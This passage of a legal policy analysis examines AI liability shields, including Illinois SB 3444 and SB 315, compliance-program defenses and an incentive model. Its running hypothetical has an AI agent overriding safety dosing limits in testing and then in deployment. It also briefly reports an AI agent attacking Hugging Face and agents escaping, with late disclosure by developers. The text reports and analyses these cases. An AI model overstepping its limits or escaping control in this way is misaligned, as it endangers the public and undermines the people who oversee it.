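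The protocol must also describe how the developer will monitor a deployed model, but the bill protects a developer that followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. On a literal reading, Northmere could promise to watch for dosing errors, cancel the monitoring the week after release, and keep its immunity. Reyes's lawyers could argue that cancelling it was reckless, but they would have to prove that Northmere knew how serious the risk was. Deleting "prior to the release" from the bill would have closed most of this gap.

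In the second document, a transparency report, the developer summarizes the results of its assessments and the steps it took to address the risks. This demands a little more than the invented state law in the waterworks example, under which Northmere could omit its results and still file a truthful document. A lenient court might still accept "testing found a small number of overrides" as a summary of four in 200. The developer may redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information. Unlike the RISE Act, SB 3444 allows the developer to redact trade secrets that bear on safety, and does not require it to justify a redaction.

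The developer would not have to meet either requirement, or publish anything, for a model if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risk from a model that it evaluated earlier in a similar way. Many new models are small improvements on the last one, and small improvements add up. Northmere could evaluate its first agent thoroughly and then release five successors, each only slightly different from the one before. The bill seems to require a comparison with a model that the developer actually evaluated. That would keep the exemption from covering every successor, but only if the developer admits that the total difference has become material.

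The bill also doesn't specify who must prove that the developer met the conditions. Courts usually put that burden on a defendant that claims a statutory defense, so Northmere would probably have to show that it had followed its protocol. It is less clear whether Reyes would have to prove recklessness or Northmere would have to disprove it, and the answer could decide many cases.

### How a European signature would count in Illinois

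SB 3444 also lets a developer qualify without publishing the two documents. The bill deems a developer to have complied if it has "produced" a similar protocol and "agrees to be bound" by the safety and security requirements the EU has adopted under Article 56 of its AI Act. Those requirements are presumably the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice.

The Illinois bill would make signing the Code a much stronger shield than it is in the EU. Signing shows the Commission an intention to comply and may help to reduce a fine, while in Illinois it would help to block claims for the deaths of a hundred people. The developer would have to agree to the requirements but wouldn't have to show that it had carried them out. Suppose Northmere signed the Code, wrote a protocol and then skipped half of the tests it had promised. The Commission could fine it for breaking the AI Act, but an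 Illinois court might have to treat it as having complied.

A careful judge might avoid that result. A company that never meant to keep its promise arguably did not agree to be bound, and it is unclear whether anyone can be "bound" by a voluntary code. But victims would have to win these arguments. The drafter could have made them unnecessary by requiring the developer to comply with the Code at the time of release.

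A worse flaw is that the clause deems the developer to have complied with all of subsection (a), which also contains the exception for intentional and reckless harm. A bold lawyer could argue that a signatory keeps its immunity even if it acted recklessly. The official synopsis seems to apply the clause only to the publishing requirements, and a court would probably agree, since acting without intent isn't something a company "complies" with. Still, leaving it unclear whether reckless developers can escape liability for mass deaths is a serious drafting mistake.

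A developer could also qualify through an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement would have to give the agency access to the developer's models for research and evaluation, and permission to release information about evaluations of public models. The developer would then file a certificate with the Illinois attorney general to confirm that the agreement met the bill's terms. The developer would qualify even if the agency concluded that a model was dangerous, although ignoring such a warning would be strong evidence of recklessness.

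The bill prohibits materially false or misleading statements, and omissions of material facts, only in that certificate, and it sets no penalty for them. It has no such rule for the safety protocol or the transparency report, where a developer would describe the actual danger. Reyes could make a good argument that a false report is not a "summary of the results" and therefore does not earn immunity, but a drafter who wanted honest documents would have written that rule into the bill.

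Finally, a developer that complies with another state's "substantially similar" framework would count as complying with the Illinois bill. California's frontier AI act, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It gives them no immunity from lawsuits by injured people. If an Illinois court found the two laws similar enough, a developer could gain immunity in Illinois by doing what California already requires, and the public in Illinois would lose its claims without getting anything new in return.

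### OpenAI, Anthropic and the end of the bill

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 surprised people who followed AI legislation. PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, described it as a shift from defending against restrictive bills to supporting one that critics found unusually permissive. OpenAI's representative told lawmakers that the company wanted to avoid inconsistent state rules. The bill would have helped, since it accepts European, federal and other states' arrangements and expires if Congress passes overlapping requirements. But a state can recognize other governments' paperwork without giving up its residents' legal claims.

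Anthropic opposed the bill and said transparency laws should also hold developers accountable. OpenAI had dropped its support for the safe harbor by May. Both companies had signed the EU Code, so each could have used the European route to immunity.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) went to the Senate's AI and Social Media committee on 18 February. The Senate set four successive deadlines for it. When the last one arrived on 22 May, the bill went back to the Assignments committee, where bills often stay for good. The bill's record lists no vote, and the bill will lapse when the current legislature ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers revive it first.

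### What Illinois passed instead

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July. It requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and undergo audits, and it penalizes false statements. These requirements are mandatory, whereas under SB 3444 a developer could have published nothing and accepted ordinary liability. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, which supported SB 315, said it "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure", according to Illinois Senate Democrats.

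The penalty for false statements fills one of SB 3444's largest gaps, but the waterworks example shows its limits. Northmere would have made a false statement if it reported "none in 200", but if it truthfully wrote that it had tested for overrides and taken steps against them, whether that counted as a false statement would depend on whether leaving out the figure made the report misleading. The audits matter more in that case, because an auditor can ask to see the figure.

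Reyes should still be able to sue Northmere for negligence, just as she could before SB 315. Her claim doesn't depend on SB 315, and Illinois courts do not read a statute as abolishing an ordinary tort claim unless the legislature has made that clear. She can't sue Northmere for breaking SB 315 itself, because only the state can enforce it. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* reports that individuals cannot sue under the law. The headline could give the impression that the law bars lawsuits over AI, but the article also discusses consumers' other legal options.

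SB 315 may help a plaintiff who sues a developer. If the developer skipped a required risk assessment, an Illinois court could treat that violation as evidence of negligence. The plaintiff's lawyers could also use incident reports to work out which records to request. The law takes effect in January 2027, so no court has yet decided how far plaintiffs can rely on it.

### Congress turns toward liability

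In the autumn of 2026, several federal proposals took the opposite approach to SB 3444. One was Representative Lori Trahan's October draft on suing developers, which appears to be the CLAIM Act. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A Senate draft from that autumn would impose a legal duty of care on developers.

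A duty of care would settle the first thing Reyes has to prove, because Northmere could no longer argue that it owed nothing to people who drank the water but never bought its product. She would still have to prove that Northmere was careless. A later amendment could turn the draft into a compliance shield by adding one sentence saying that a developer meets its duty by publishing a protocol. Clauses that define how a developer meets the duty may be far from the clause that creates it, so readers of these drafts would need to look for them separately.

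The Trump administration also seemed to favor liability at first. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) wrote that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and expected conflicts over who would pay. But within a month, the White House was advising federal agencies to be more lenient with companies that report cyber incidents.

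### The White House's advice on reporting incidents

The advice came from a 12 November meeting of the AI task force that President Trump set up in late September. Accounts disagree about whom the task force wanted to protect. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story based on a statement from an administration spokesperson, says that members discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the beneficiaries as companies affected by AI-driven attacks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

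An anonymous official gave a broader account, reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). According to the official, the task force wanted to encourage AI companies to report major incidents themselves. It told agencies that their old thresholds for acting against companies might be outdated and might discourage reporting, and asked them to limit liability for at least 12 months. The site called this a reversal because the task force had warned developers a month earlier to report and deal with safety incidents or face unspecified consequences.

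When an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face was the victim and OpenAI was the developer. A policy for victims would let Hugging Face admit to weak passwords without a penalty, while a policy for developers would let OpenAI admit that its agent had escaped. Both might be sensible, but a policy for developers would protect the company that created the danger, so it should require more in return. The spokesperson's statement and the think tank's summary both suggest a policy for victims, so the narrower version is more likely. The official may also have meant AI companies that had been attacked.

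There is a good case for protecting developers' reports too. The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A regulator that hears about an escape on the first day can warn other companies, which is much more useful than a fine a year later. But a report made only after a researcher has caught the developer is of very little use to the regulator. Colorado's rule would deny protection to such a report because the company had to find the problem itself, whereas the task force's reported condition, that the company report "voluntarily" and "in good faith", might still protect it.

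The White House then put its plan into a memo dated 7 December. Agencies are to spend 12 months encouraging companies to share information about cyber threats, including incidents that no law requires them to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Agencies must also review their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report. The Korean article *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) adds that the memo covers individuals as well as companies, if they report in order to repair or prevent damage.

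The memo builds on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share technical data about cyber threats. Nobody can sue a company for sharing the data in the approved way, but customers can still sue it for the carelessness that let the hackers in. Congress has kept the law in force only through short extensions. Stan writes that its protections lapsed in January, but *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps them in place until 11 December, and the Korean account gives the same date. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035.

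*Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), criticizes senators who want to limit both technology firms' liability and the states' power to act against them. The memo is milder than the senators' proposal, since an agency can decide not to bring its own case but can't cancel a patient's lawsuit or stop a state attorney general from acting.

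It also doesn't protect the company's written report. If Northmere told a federal agency everything about its agent's overrides, the agency might agree not to seek a penalty, but Reyes's lawyers could still ask for the report unless another law protected it. The agencies have a year to propose their changes, so a developer that reports an incident this month is relying on a promise that no agency has yet turned into a rule. Its lawyers should get any assurance in writing before they send the report.

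## When a compliance program protects against criminal charges

A compliance program is the set of rules, training, checks and records a company uses to prevent and detect crimes by its staff. In the United States, a good program can lead prosecutors not to charge the company and can lower its fine after a conviction, but it isn't a defense at trial. In the UK and Italy, it can be a complete defense to certain crimes, though few companies have used it successfully. Executives charged personally can't use these defenses, and the company's records may be the main evidence against them.

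Suppose that before the waterworks bought Northmere's agent, a salesman told the town that the agent had never overridden a safety limit in testing. He had seen the "four in 200" figure but lied to win the contract. That is fraud, and a prosecutor could charge both the salesman and Northmere with it.

### Why a program is no defense in an American trial

Federal law generally makes a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company forbade it. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association. His managers had told him twice to take no part in such a boycott, but the appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction. Northmere's rule against misleading customers would therefore not protect it from conviction.

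The overrides themselves are harder to prosecute. A company becomes guilty through the people who act for it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2024), which contains the rules for punishing convicted companies, defines an agent as an "individual", so Northmere's software doesn't qualify. A prosecutor would need to find either a person at Northmere who committed a crime or an offense that requires no guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* calls it a "responsibility gap" when an AI agent does something criminal and nobody is responsible.

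### Persuading prosecutors not to charge

American prosecutors have broad freedom to decide whether to charge a company. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) dates the Justice Department's practice of weighing compliance programs in that decision to a 1999 memo.

In March 2026 the Department of Justice released its first department-wide policy on corporate crime, which excludes antitrust cases. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates with the investigation and fixes the problem, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. Fixing the problem includes finding the root cause, disciplining staff, keeping business records and running a compliance program suited to the company's risks, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Prosecutors in the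 department's new Fraud Division should also follow its broader corporate policies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*.

To earn this protection, Northmere would have to discover the salesman's lie and report it. Having a compliance program isn't enough, but a good one makes that more likely. If someone at the company regularly compares sales claims with test results, Northmere may catch the lie before the town does. If it has only a handbook, it will probably first hear about the lie from an investigator, too late to report it voluntarily.

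Campus Eye Management, a New Jersey optometry practice, was the first healthcare company to avoid charges under the new policy, according to Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy*. But a developer can't rely on the policy as it could on a statute, because prosecutors judge whether a company has met the conditions, and American courts generally don't let companies enforce the department's internal policies.

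### How prosecutors recognize a paper program

The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) has prosecutors ask whether a program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors look at the program both at the time of the crime and when they decide whether to charge, so a company can get some credit for fixing problems in between. Marnee Rand of the Justice Department said in March 2026 that companies should start these fixes as soon as the facts emerge, without waiting for settlement talks, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*.

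A "paper program" exists in documents but has little effect on how the company works. Many of the department's follow-up questions concern facts that are hard to fake afterwards. Prosecutors may ask whether compliance staff have ever stopped or changed a deal, and whether management has refused their funding requests. They may also compare the technology the company uses to find business with the technology it uses to detect risks. At Northmere, a prosecutor would want to know who could have delayed the release after four overrides, and whether that person had ever delayed a release.

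The 2024 document also includes questions about AI, such as what "baseline of human decision-making" a company uses to assess it. Northmere might have compared its agent with human operators. If the operators exceeded dosing limits once in 10,000 jobs, the agent's four times in 200 would look terrible. A company that had never made the comparison would have trouble showing that it took the risk seriously.

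Those questions mostly concern companies that use AI. On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced new guidance covering companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence". Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026) explains that this is the department's term for advanced AI. Developers can probably now expect questions about how they build and release models, as well as how their staff use them.

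### Three points off the fine

If a court convicts a company anyway, the sentencing guidelines give credit for an "effective compliance and ethics program". To qualify, the company needs rules against crime, a board that understands and oversees the program, and a named senior manager in charge. The program's day-to-day managers must have adequate resources and direct access to the board. The company must also train its staff, try to keep known wrongdoers out of positions of authority, audit itself, protect employees who report crimes, punish offenders and regularly reassess its risks. A program can count as effective even if it failed to prevent the crime, since otherwise no convicted company would qualify.

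Ignoring industry practice or government standards counts against the company, but following them doesn't prove that its compliance program was effective, much as in a negligence case.

The judge starts with a culpability score of five points, adjusts it, and uses the result to determine how much to multiply a base fine. Suppose Northmere's base fine for the fraud is $10 million. At five points, the guidelines recommend a fine of $10–20 million. An effective program subtracts three points, which lowers the range to $4–8 million. Judges must calculate this range but don't have to follow it.

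A company gets more points off for reporting its own crime than for having a compliance program. It gets five points off if it reports promptly, before the government is about to find out, and then cooperates fully and accepts responsibility. That alone would bring Northmere's score to zero and its fine to between $500,000 and $2 million. This is the lowest range, so the three points for the program would not reduce the fine further.

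A company loses the three points if it learns of the crime and unreasonably delays reporting it. Whether it keeps them also depends on who was involved. Northmere could keep them if the liar was a junior salesman with no power to negotiate contracts. If a sales manager knew and did nothing, the judge must presume that the program was ineffective unless Northmere proves otherwise. Northmere generally loses the points outright if the head of sales knew, or if she was "willfully ignorant" (she had good reason to investigate and didn't).

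Northmere could still get the deduction, but only if the person running the program reported directly to the board, the program caught the fraud before outsiders did or were likely to, Northmere promptly reported the fraud, and nobody who ran the program was involved in it.

This calculation doesn't apply to environmental crimes. A federal charge over the contaminated water, rather than the sales pitch, would probably be for an environmental crime. The judge would then set the fine under general sentencing law, without the three-point deduction.

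### Eleven companies in thirty years

Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, according to Grilli and colleagues' report for the U.S. Sentencing Commission. Courts applied the fine guidelines to 2,421 of them, and only 11 of those, or about 0.5 percent, earned the deduction for an effective compliance program. None of the 11 had reported its own crime. In fiscal 2025, one of the 36 organizations scored under the fine guidelines had an effective program, and none earned the self-reporting reduction, according to the Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*.

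These figures cover only convicted companies, so they would make compliance programs look almost worthless even if the programs prevented most convictions. Suppose employees at 200 companies commit the same fraud, and half the companies have strong programs while the other half have none. If prosecutors convict five companies with programs and 80 without, only about 6 percent of the convicted companies (five of 85) will have had strong programs, even though having one cut the risk of conviction from 80 percent to 5 percent.

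Nobody knows how closely this resembles reality. The Justice Department announces some of the cases it declines, but it doesn't publish a full list of the companies it investigated and didn't charge. Companies also avoid charges for reasons that may have nothing to do with their compliance programs. *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases* (Jaeger, 2026) reports a count by the campaign group Public Citizen that includes criminal investigations, lawsuits and settlements from the Biden years.

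The Commission's data suggest other explanations for the low number. About 90 percent of the sentenced organizations had no compliance program, and 70 percent had fewer than 50 employees. In 58 percent of the cases under the fine guidelines, managers had taken part in the crime or tolerated it, which often disqualifies a company from the deduction. In a firm of 20 people, the boss responsible for enforcing the program may well be the one committing the crime. But the lack of a program explains less than it used to, since 58 percent of the organizations sentenced in fiscal 2021 had one.

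The median fine over the thirty years was $100,000. Reducing it by 60 percent would save $60,000, which would barely cover a compliance officer's salary for a year. So for most companies, a program is worth its cost only if it prevents crimes or helps the company avoid charges.

### Adequate and reasonable procedures in the UK

Under the UK's Bribery Act, which took effect in 2011, a company commits a crime if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it. The company has a full defense if it proves, to the ordinary civil standard, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Government guidance recommends procedures proportionate to the risk, commitment from senior management, risk assessment, checks on business partners, training and regular review.

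No company publicly won an acquittal with this defense between 2011 and 2024. The best-known attempt was by Skansen Interiors, an office refurbishment firm with about 30 employees. Its managing director had agreed to pay bribes to win contracts. A new chief executive discovered the payments, and the firm reported them to the authorities. At trial it argued that a small firm in an open-plan office didn't need elaborate rules, and that its staff knew bribery was wrong. The jury convicted it in 2018. The law offered Skansen a full defense, but the firm might have done better under today's American policy, which offers no such defense at trial and instead rewards companies for reporting themselves.

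Large companies, including Rolls-Royce and Airbus, have preferred deferred prosecution agreements, under which they pay a penalty and improve their programs while prosecutors suspend the charges. These agreements avoid a trial, so courts get few chances to decide what "adequate" means. The UK record has the same selection problem as the American one, because prosecutors shouldn't bring a case if they expect the defense to succeed.

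A similar offense of failing to prevent fraud took effect on 1 September 2025. It applies only to large organizations, which have a defense if they had "reasonable procedures" or if it was reasonable to have none. If Northmere were large enough and the customer were an English water company, the salesman's lie could make Northmere guilty even if no director knew. Its best defense would be a rule that staff must check every safety claim against the test records, and evidence that they followed it.

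The Home Office warns that even strict compliance with its guidance on the fraud offense is not a safe harbor, because a company may have failed to address unusual risks it faces. An AI developer could easily be in that position. The offense is too new to have a meaningful success rate.

### Italy's organizational models

Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 makes companies liable for certain crimes that managers or employees commit for the company's benefit, including fraud against public bodies. A company can defend itself with an "organizational model", a compliance program adopted and put into effect before the crime. If an ordinary employee committed the crime, an effective model normally protects the company. If a senior manager did, the company must prove that the model was suitable, that an independent internal body supervised it properly, and that the manager fraudulently evaded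 it. Companies can base their models on trade association codes, but judges decide whether a model suits the company using it.

The case of the construction company Impregilo shows how long such a defense can take. Its chairman and chief executive misled investors by changing figures that staff had prepared for public statements. A Milan judge cleared the company in 2009 because the two men had evaded a suitable compliance program. In 2013 Italy's highest court set aside the acquittal, partly because it doubted that changing a draft counted as fraudulent evasion. The same court upheld the company's acquittal in a judgment published in 2022, almost two decades after the false statements.

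There are no reliable national figures for how often the defense succeeds, but published acquittals are rare enough that lawyers still treat Impregilo's as a landmark. Adopting a compliance program after the crime can still reduce a company's fine, and the company can avoid a ban on doing business if it also compensates victims and gives up its profit from the crime.

### What the records prove about executives

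A company that wants leniency may have to help convict its own managers. Under the sentencing guidelines, a main test of full cooperation is whether the company has given investigators enough information to identify the people responsible. Northmere might therefore improve its chance of leniency by handing over a report that incriminates the executive who read it. Between fiscal 2000 and 2021, 53 percent of organizations sentenced in US federal courts had at least one individual co-defendant.

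Suppose the executive is Hale, the head of engineering, who approved the agent's release. A state prosecutor charges her with recklessly endangering the people who drank the water. In many states, the prosecutor must prove that she consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that doing so was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would have acted.

If a respected standard called for 200 simulated jobs and accepted overrides in 2 percent of them, Hale could argue that the risk was justified because she had reasonably relied on the standard. But her argument would be weak if she knew something the standard didn't take into account. For example, an engineer might have emailed her that all four overrides happened while the agent was clearing a backlog, which was how the waterworks planned to use it.

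The test report would help the prosecutor prove that Hale knew of the danger. Her response, and her record of it, could matter just as much. Suppose her note read, "Four in 200. Release it, the customer is waiting." A jury could easily find that reckless. Suppose instead she recorded the same figure but explained that she had fitted and tested a separate valve to limit the dose. That note would also prove that she knew about the overrides, but it would be good evidence that she didn't disregard them, even if the valve later failed.

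Stewart Parnell, the head of the Peanut Corporation of America, wrote "just ship it" in an email about products still awaiting salmonella test results. Investigators later linked the company's products to an outbreak that sickened more than 700 people. An outside auditor had rated one of the company's plants "superior", but the rating didn't protect Parnell from prosecution. In 2015 a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison for crimes that included fraud and selling contaminated food.

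A damaging message doesn't always lead to a conviction, though. Mark Forkner, a Boeing pilot accused of deceiving regulators about the 737 MAX, told a colleague in a message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors relied on the message, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Hale would also have taken a risk by not opening the test report, because courts can treat willful blindness as knowledge. Under *Global-Tech* (2011), a patent case in which the Supreme Court drew on criminal law, a person is willfully blind if she believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. Proving this is harder than proving that she read a report in her inbox, so executives still have some reason to prefer not to know.

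Some crimes don't require knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict liability offenses, which need no proof of a guilty mind, for AI developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks.

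The senators who want to make AI's makers and users criminally liable argue that this would give companies more reason to combat cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360. The effect on record-keeping would depend on the state of mind prosecutors had to prove. If they had to prove recklessness, an executive like Hale might feel safer not receiving the "four in 200" report. Under strict liability, a court could convict her even if she had been careful, but she would gain nothing by staying ignorant and would want the figure early enough to fix the agent.

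## How a shield changes what a company does and writes down, with numbers

A compliance shield can make it cheaper for a developer to leave a known hazard alone than to fix it, and cheaper to leave the hazard out of its records than to write it down. Whether it does depends mostly on what the company must do to earn the protection and how likely someone is to find out if it didn't. A small model with invented figures shows how these incentives work.

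Suppose a serious dosing accident with Northmere's agent would cause $400 million of harm, and the chance of one is 2 percent. Northmere can lower that chance to 0.5 percent by spending $4 million to fit separate valves that limit the dose. Assume for now that Northmere cares only about money and always has to pay for all the harm after an accident.

### Whether to fix the hazard

Northmere's expected liability is the chance of an accident times what it would pay. Without the valves, that is 2 percent of $400 million, or $8 million. With them, it is 0.5 percent of $400 million, or $2 million. The valves cost $4 million and reduce its expected liability by $6 million, so Northmere installs them.

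Now suppose a new law removes 80 percent of liability for any developer that files a safety protocol. After an accident, Northmere would pay $80 million instead of $400 million. Its expected liability falls to $1.6 million without the valves and $0.4 million with them. The valves now save it only $1.2 million but still cost $4 million, so Northmere leaves them out, and the protocol it files may still be truthful. The valves would have prevented $6 million of expected harm, most of which now falls on the patients.

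A better law would require the valves as well as the filing, and would remove the shield if someone discovered after an accident that the valves were missing. Complying would cost Northmere $4.4 million, including $4 million for the valves and $0.4 million in expected liability. If it filed the protocol but skipped the valves, its expected liability would range from $1.6 million if nobody would notice they were missing to $8 million if someone was certain to notice.

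Each percentage point in the chance of discovery therefore adds $64,000 to the expected cost of skipping the valves ($6.4 million divided by 100). Skipping them is cheaper until the chance reaches about 44 percent (2.8 ÷ 6.4), where the added cost equals the $2.8 million difference between $4.4 million and $1.6 million. At a 25 percent chance, skipping costs $3.2 million, so Northmere skips the valves. At 50 percent it costs $4.8 million, so Northmere fits them.

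Investigators would almost certainly notice a missing valve. It would be much harder for them to show that Northmere had skipped half of a promised testing program, so the same shield might work for hardware but not for tests.

### Whether to record it

Suppose instead that Northmere leaves the hazard unfixed and only has to decide whether to record it. Candor, meaning an accurate record of known hazards and failures, helps the patients' lawyers. Say that if an accident happens, having written down "four in 200" raises the chance that a court holds Northmere liable from 40 percent to 90 percent.

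Without a shield, the expected cost is $7.2 million for honesty (2 percent × 90 percent × $400 million) and $3.2 million for omission (2 percent × 40 percent × $400 million). If every company that files gets the 80 percent shield, those costs fall to $1.44 million and $0.64 million.

Supporters of shields are therefore partly right about records. The shield reduces the extra cost of honesty from $4 million to $0.8 million. If an accurate record were worth $1 million to Northmere's engineers, the company would keep one only with the shield. But omission is still cheaper, because a company gets the same discount whether it is honest or silent. The law has also removed Northmere's reason to fit the valves.

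Honesty can cost a company less than omission if it loses the shield when an omission is discovered. An omission then costs $0.64 million if nobody discovers it and $3.2 million if somebody does, a difference of $2.56 million. Honesty costs $0.8 million more than an undiscovered omission, so it is cheaper on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 0.8 ÷ 2.56, or about 31 percent.

That calculation assumes that discovery affects only the shield. In practice, a court that learned Northmere had hidden the figure would probably be more willing to find it careless. If discovery also raised the chance of liability to 90 percent, a discovered omission would cost $7.2 million, and disclosing the figure would cost less than hiding it once the chance of discovery passed about 12 percent.

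For honesty to be a company's better choice, the shield must also keep protecting a company that admits to a hazard it hasn't fixed. Developers do face this situation, though some people will find such protection hard to accept. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) asked what protects a developer that discloses a risk before it has a remedy, and suggested safe harbors. Worry about liability may already affect what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only four of 13 companies both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. It also notes that reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely.

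### When liability is too weak for a shield to work

The calculation for the valves assumed that Northmere always pays after an accident, but victims may not sue or may be unable to prove their case. The table shows what happens when courts hold Northmere liable less often, whether or not it has fitted the valves. The "policed shield" requires the valves and removes 80 percent of liability, and Northmere is certain to lose it if the valves are missing.

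| Share of accidents for which Northmere is liable | Rule | Cost with valves | Cost without valves | Northmere's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No shield | $6.0 million | $8.0 million | Fits them |
| 100% | Policed shield | $4.4 million | $8.0 million | Fits them |
| 60% | No shield | $5.2 million | $4.8 million | Skips them |
| 60% | Policed shield | $4.24 million | $4.8 million | Fits them |
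| 40% | No shield | $4.8 million | $3.2 million | Skips them |
| 40% | Policed shield | $4.16 million | $3.2 million | Skips them |

When courts impose liability after 60 percent of accidents, the policed shield does better than ordinary liability. The valves make an accident less likely under either rule, but under the shield they also reduce what Northmere pays for any accident that still happens. With these figures, the valves become worth fitting under the policed shield once courts impose liability after about 53 percent of accidents, compared with 67 percent without a shield.

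At 40 percent, Northmere would not fit the valves even if policing were perfect. The valves alone cost $4 million, and its expected liability without them is at most $3.2 million, so even complete immunity in return for fitting them would not be worth the cost. A shield can save a company no more than the liability it would otherwise expect, so a legislature can't use one to get much safety from companies that rarely have to pay.

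If courts catch Northmere after only 40 percent of accidents, they could bring its expected liability back to $8 million by charging it $1 billion each time ($400 million divided by 0.4). Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, recommend something like this for crimes by a company's employees, with high penalties that are reduced for companies that monitor their staff and report wrongdoing. But even a company that did everything right would owe the harm divided by the chance of detection, which in this example is $1 billion. By that standard, an 80 percent discount on the harm itself is far too generous.

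Outside checks can raise both the chance of discovery and the chance of liability. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model an AI vendor whose customer would find it expensive to switch to a competitor. The vendor makes its system just open enough to inspection to win the contract. In their example, which also uses invented figures, eliminating the harm would take an effort of 0.60. The vendor chooses 0.23 when switching is expensive and nobody audits it independently, and 0.33 when switching is easier. It reaches 0.60 only when the model adds strong independent audits, and Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit done for show would contribute little.

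### Whether to look for hazards at all

Northmere could also skip the 200 simulated jobs. With no test results to find, the chance of liability after an accident might again be 40 percent, for an expected cost of $3.2 million. If Northmere ran the tests and found the overrides, it would have to choose between $7.2 million in expected liability and at least $4 million for the valves. It would fit the valves, but it can foresee before testing that either choice would cost more than the $3.2 million it expects to lose by not testing.

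*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) found the same problem in pollution law. A company that investigates itself makes its violations easier for the regulator to find. Companies therefore investigate too little, both under strict liability and under rules that punish only carelessness. For example, the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, paid for a costly review of its operations and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors told the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that the state would otherwise never have known about.

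Their main proposal is a higher penalty for companies that didn't investigate. For Northmere, the penalty after an accident would be about $444 million if it had tested the agent ($400 million divided by 0.9) and $1 billion if it hadn't. Leaving the hazard unfixed would then cost an expected $8 million whether or not Northmere tested, while testing and fitting the valves would cost $6 million. Northmere would get the lower penalty if it tested, even if it fixed nothing and told nobody.

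Pfaff and Sanchirico admit that a regulator often can't tell how hard a company looked for violations. They suggest relying on visible signs, such as how the regulator learned of the violation, whether the company disclosed it, and what the company corrected. Each is an imperfect measure of how seriously the company investigated.

AI developers may have even less reason to look for dangers. In the model in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026), a company must divert resources from building its product to study the harm the product might do. If regulators allow products whose dangers are unknown but fine companies for known dangers, companies don't investigate, because finding a danger would only bring a fine. If regulators can also ban a product without proof of harm, a company may investigate to avoid the ban, provided the fine would leave it some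 profit. Competition makes each company investigate less, although several competitors may together learn more than a monopolist would.

Their model covers products that a company can't easily change after finding the harm. It therefore fits a danger built into an AI model's training better than one Northmere could remove by rewriting an instruction.

### Combining a safety standard with liability

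Governments can control dangerous activities with safety rules before an accident or with liability after one. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, argues for using both in most cases, because each has a different weakness. The regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it sets the same standard for all of them. Companies know their own risks better, but under liability alone they take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

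A company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where p(x) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance of a lawsuit, h is the harm and y is what the company owns. Northmere's q is low, at 40 percent.

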